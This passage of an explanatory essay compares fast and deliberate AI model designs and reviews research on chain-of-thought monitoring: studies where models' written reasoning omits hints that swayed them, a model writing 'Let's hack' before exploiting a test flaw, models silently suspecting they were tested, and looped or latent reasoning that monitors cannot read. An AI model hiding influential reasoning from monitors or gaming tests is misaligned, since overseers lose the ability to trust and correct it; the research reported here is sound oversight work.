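The companies that merged quick and deliberate answers still sell models that differ in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, twice the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A customer can get a better answer by making the cheaper model think longer or by paying for the stronger one. The effort setting doesn't change which model answers. Usually a person chooses the model, but sometimes it depends on a price plan or quota. When subscribers to one of OpenAI's Pro plans use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6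 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6, regardless of how hard their next question is.

Some automatic routing remains. If safety filters block a request to Fable 5.2, developers can have it sent automatically to an older Claude model. Anthropic is also testing an "advisor" arrangement, in which one model does the work and consults another that is at least as capable. When the first model is cheap and the advisor is expensive, this is close to SOFAI's design, except that both models can deliberate.

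A customer who switches models partway through a task can lose reasoning that a single model would have kept. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the text carries over but the earlier reasoning does not, and Anthropic warns that the next turn may be slower and more expensive. OpenAI's models can reuse saved reasoning only within the same family. These limits are probably not purely technical. Fable 5.2 can use Opus 5.5's reasoning, but Opus 5.5 cannot use Fable 5.2's, which works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This suggests that Anthropic is also protecting the reasoning from copying.

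In April 2026, OpenAI added a new fast path to ChatGPT, which can now reply to common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, with prepared answers. These replies don't use the user's past chats, and users can turn them off. When thousands of people ask a question in the same form, even the quickest pass through a large network may take more computation than necessary.

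The clearest remaining division between fast and slow parts is in ChatGPT's voice mode. People notice a pause of a second or two in conversation, so OpenAI uses a dedicated model, GPT-Live, that can listen and speak at the same time. Since September 2026, GPT-Live has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or reason through harder questions. Conversation requires quick responses, much as keeping a robot balanced does, and OpenAI used a separate fast network to provide them, as Figure and NVIDIA did.

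## Whether the design affects how well reasoning can be inspected

The modularity argument also applies to oversight, because people can read, test or stop a separate reasoner's work where it connects to the rest of the system. When GPT-Live passes a hard question to GPT-6 Astra, a separate network, OpenAI's engineers can record the request and the answer, test Astra on its own, or block the call.

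Separating deliberation into its own system may not make it easier to inspect, because the boundary between systems shows only what passes through it. In Figure's robot controller Helix, the large network is clearly separate from the small one, but it sends the small one a list of numbers that nobody can read. A single language model has no such boundary, yet it can write a chain of thought with pages of intermediate steps that anyone can read. How well people can inspect deliberation therefore depends on whether the steps come out in a readable form and whether those steps produced the answer.

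### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses how far people can rely on a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of harmful behaviour. The paper distinguishes models that have to write out their reasoning from models that only tend to.

A transformer has to write out some of its reasoning when a problem needs more serial steps than it has layers. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can usually understand what it writes, because models learned to write from human text. The theorems about depth don't guarantee that the text will be understandable, since a network could in principle give ordinary words private meanings and compute just as well.

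Models often write out their reasoning on easier problems even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and a monitor can catch that. But written reasoning that looks harmless on an easy problem is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the model could have done the relevant thinking within a single forward pass, without writing it down. Even on a hard problem, the model needs to write out only some of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

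Reward training like DeepSeek's scores the final answer and not the reasoning, so it doesn't directly push the model to make its steps look good. But in a shared design, training a model's answers to please people can also change its chain of thought, because many of the same parameters produce both. Suppose raters prefer confident answers. The model learns to express fewer doubts in its answers, and it may then write down fewer doubts in its reasoning, although it is no more certain than before.

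A reasoner with its own parameters would avoid at least part of this problem. Jacob Drori and colleagues, in a paper for a 2026 conference, showed that training only a model's outputs to look safe can make its chain of thought less revealing. They report that their remedies, one of which was to have separate models write the reasoning and the output, made reasoning easier to monitor at a given level of performance. This is the best oversight argument for separate parameters, though it concerns separating reasoning from the final answer, not deliberate answers from quick ones.

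### What models leave out

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

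However, a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning through the problem, so the models may have written these chains to justify answers they had already reached. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains such failures, and that a chain can be monitored once the model needs it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, reply that a model can need its chain for one part of a problem and not for another. They distinguish four levels, which the table illustrates with a model that considers patients' ages when diagnosing them.

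| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can allow for age in a single pass afterwards |
| 2 | Handling the factor itself | Age subtly affects the written working and cannot be added separately |
| 3 | Several passes in a row devoted mainly to the factor | The model has to reason about age at some length |

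Their clearest results come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and a set of thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses and 22 facts about each patient. To find out how much a fact mattered, the researchers deleted the sentence that contained it and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis, using at least a thousand chains in each condition for the cases they scored. The smallest share of right answers that must have depended on the fact is

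*(success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact*

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its right answers with the fact depended on it. If only 1% of the chains of thought behind those answers use the fact as a reason, someone reading them would miss nearly all of its influence.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the chains of reasoning used either fact as a reason, though some may have repeated it from the question.

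The model could not have reached these answers without the chains, so the chains were not rationalisations. To test where the influence entered, Bürger and colleagues also took chains that the model had written without seeing the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore worked through the reasoning the model wrote, although the text did not show it. If Conway-Smith and West are right, emotion can affect human deliberation in much the same way.

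The experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. The method estimates rates across many chains and can't assess any single chain. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the factor needs enough consecutive passes. Monitors did almost perfectly in Emmons and colleagues' experiments, which probably reached that level. If this is right, someone reading a chain of thought is much more likely to notice a long plan than a slight bias.

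*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring chains of thought for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer. Both are worth measuring, but a chain about a thyroid patient could score well on both and still omit the fact that swayed the model's diagnosis. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) presents three training methods intended to make chains of thought reveal such influences.

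### How OpenAI measures it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how much a monitor can learn about a leading model under ordinary conditions. Astra does a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. The researchers compare its answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
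- **Process.** Astra solves a problem that has few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

The score rewards a monitor for both catching real cases and clearing innocent ones. In its simplest form, it multiplies the two rates. A monitor that caught 80% of real cases and cleared 90% of innocent ones would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero. OpenAI gave the monitor three views of Astra's work and compared the results with those for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

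| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, though the gap narrows as chains get longer |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than those that had access only to actions. Astra's lower score comes mostly from its shorter chains, some of which are empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length.

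In two others it did not. In one of these, researchers changed the opinion that a patient expressed in health questions. This shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains of thought looked independent of the patient's opinion. Astra's final answers included an acknowledgment of the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An inspector who read only the chains of thought would have missed these acknowledgments.

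Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without writing anything first. It expresses difficulty as a length of time, and the result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra's written reasoning is more compressed, though people can generally understand it apart from some unclear phrases.

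The theorems allow for this improvement, since many problems that people solve in steps don't inherently require serial work. Compilation has a similar effect in the Common Model. As the quick process improves, an inspector can read less of the work.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also deliberate without writing. In Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model can use the list of numbers its last layer computes directly as its next input, instead of choosing a word. Each step can then carry more information than a single word, but a person inspecting the chain sees only numbers.

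A recurrent-depth or looped model instead runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one in 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of its middle layers. The depth of such a model is

*layers that run once + (number of loops × layers in the loop)*

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for instance, normally runs all 48 of its layers four times, so each token gets 192 layers of processing. An engineer can increase the processing by adding loops, without adding parameters or generating more text. Korbak and colleagues warn that models of these two kinds might not need to express any of their reasoning in words.

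Coconut, looped models and ordinary reasoning models that write everything out all have shared designs, since the same parameters do the quick work and the extended work. A shared design can therefore be among the easiest or hardest to inspect, depending on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping makes the written part of a model's reasoning less informative. In most of their eight tasks, the question included a user's guess at the answer, and a monitor checked whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on the guess. The other tasks included a condition that the model had to take into account. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 81.35% under ordinary conditions. Six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged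 between 67.18% and 76.92%.

Looping did not make this model hard to monitor. But it is only one model, with two loops, and it differed from the others in training data as well as architecture. Wang and colleagues could change the number of loops in the Ouro models while keeping the parameters the same. Increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the scores on some tasks when the prompt asked the model not to reveal what it had relied on. They also tried Geiping's model, but it rarely made meaningful use of the cues, so there was little for a monitor to detect.

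The question matters for current products because GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, according to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater capability, not to recurrent depth. The commentary questions whether capability is the whole explanation, since the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. Outsiders cannot settle this without a version of Astra that lacks recurrent depth.

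### What people would need in order to read it

People can inspect reasoning that stays inside a network only if they have a way to translate the network's activity. The probes that Bush and colleagues used on their Sokoban network worked well because the researchers could guess in advance what the network might store about each square. Nobody has a list of such guesses for a language model that can discuss any subject. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to turn unreadable reasoning into text, and testing what harm a model could do without any written reasoning.

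*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator of this kind from Anthropic. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study.

1. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
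3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse, so the first copy learns to write informative descriptions. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a false detail could survive if it didn't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

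Other tools give shorter readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method that lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer. Such a tool might show "Texas" while a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

Anthropic has shifted its research toward tools like these. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey says the concern that written reasoning will reveal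 less makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team made a similar move from full reverse-engineering to practical tools a year earlier.

These tools work on a network's internal activity, whether the network handles all of a system's answers or only the deliberate ones. A design with a separate reasoning system might need more of them. Anthropic's translator is made from copies of one particular model, so a system with two learned networks would probably need two translators.

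### An exact solver, a separate reasoner and a shared model

The table compares what an inspector gets from three ways of building deliberation.

| Design | What people can inspect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Every step, which a program can check against fixed rules | Whether someone stated the problem correctly |
| Separate learned reasoner | Its inputs and outputs, and its steps if it writes them | What influenced the steps, and what happened within each pass |
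| Shared model that writes its steps | The written steps | The same, and whether training for quick answers has changed the reasoning |

An exact solver is the easiest to trust because a program checks its steps, so an inspector doesn't have to ask whether the record is accurate or complete. This holds even when the work is too long for a person to follow, as with a search program that may go through millions of positions.

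For learned reasoners, readable steps matter more for inspection than separate parameters do. DeepSeek's R1 was a separate reasoning model, while V3.1 combined reasoning and quick answers in one network. Both write chains of thought that a monitor can read, although these could leave out what influenced the model. Helix has separate networks but gives an inspector no readable steps.

Separating the slow reasoner from the quick model still has some value for oversight. Engineers can test the reasoner alone and retrain the quick model without changing how the reasoner works. They can also cut the connection between the two, although they can interrupt a single model partway through its chain of thought too. If Drori and colleagues' results hold for large models, giving the reasoning its own parameters may help keep it legible.

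The evidence for this comparison is indirect. The closest test of architecture, Wang and colleagues' study, compares looped models with ordinary ones rather than shared models with separate ones. Comparing Alibaba's merged and split versions of Qwen3 would not isolate the effect of design, because the split models had three more months of development. A proper test would train one shared model and one pair of specialised models on the same data, with equal computation and the same rewards. Researchers would then add hints or delete facts, as Chen's and Bürger's teams did, and count how often each design's written reasoning revealed the effect.
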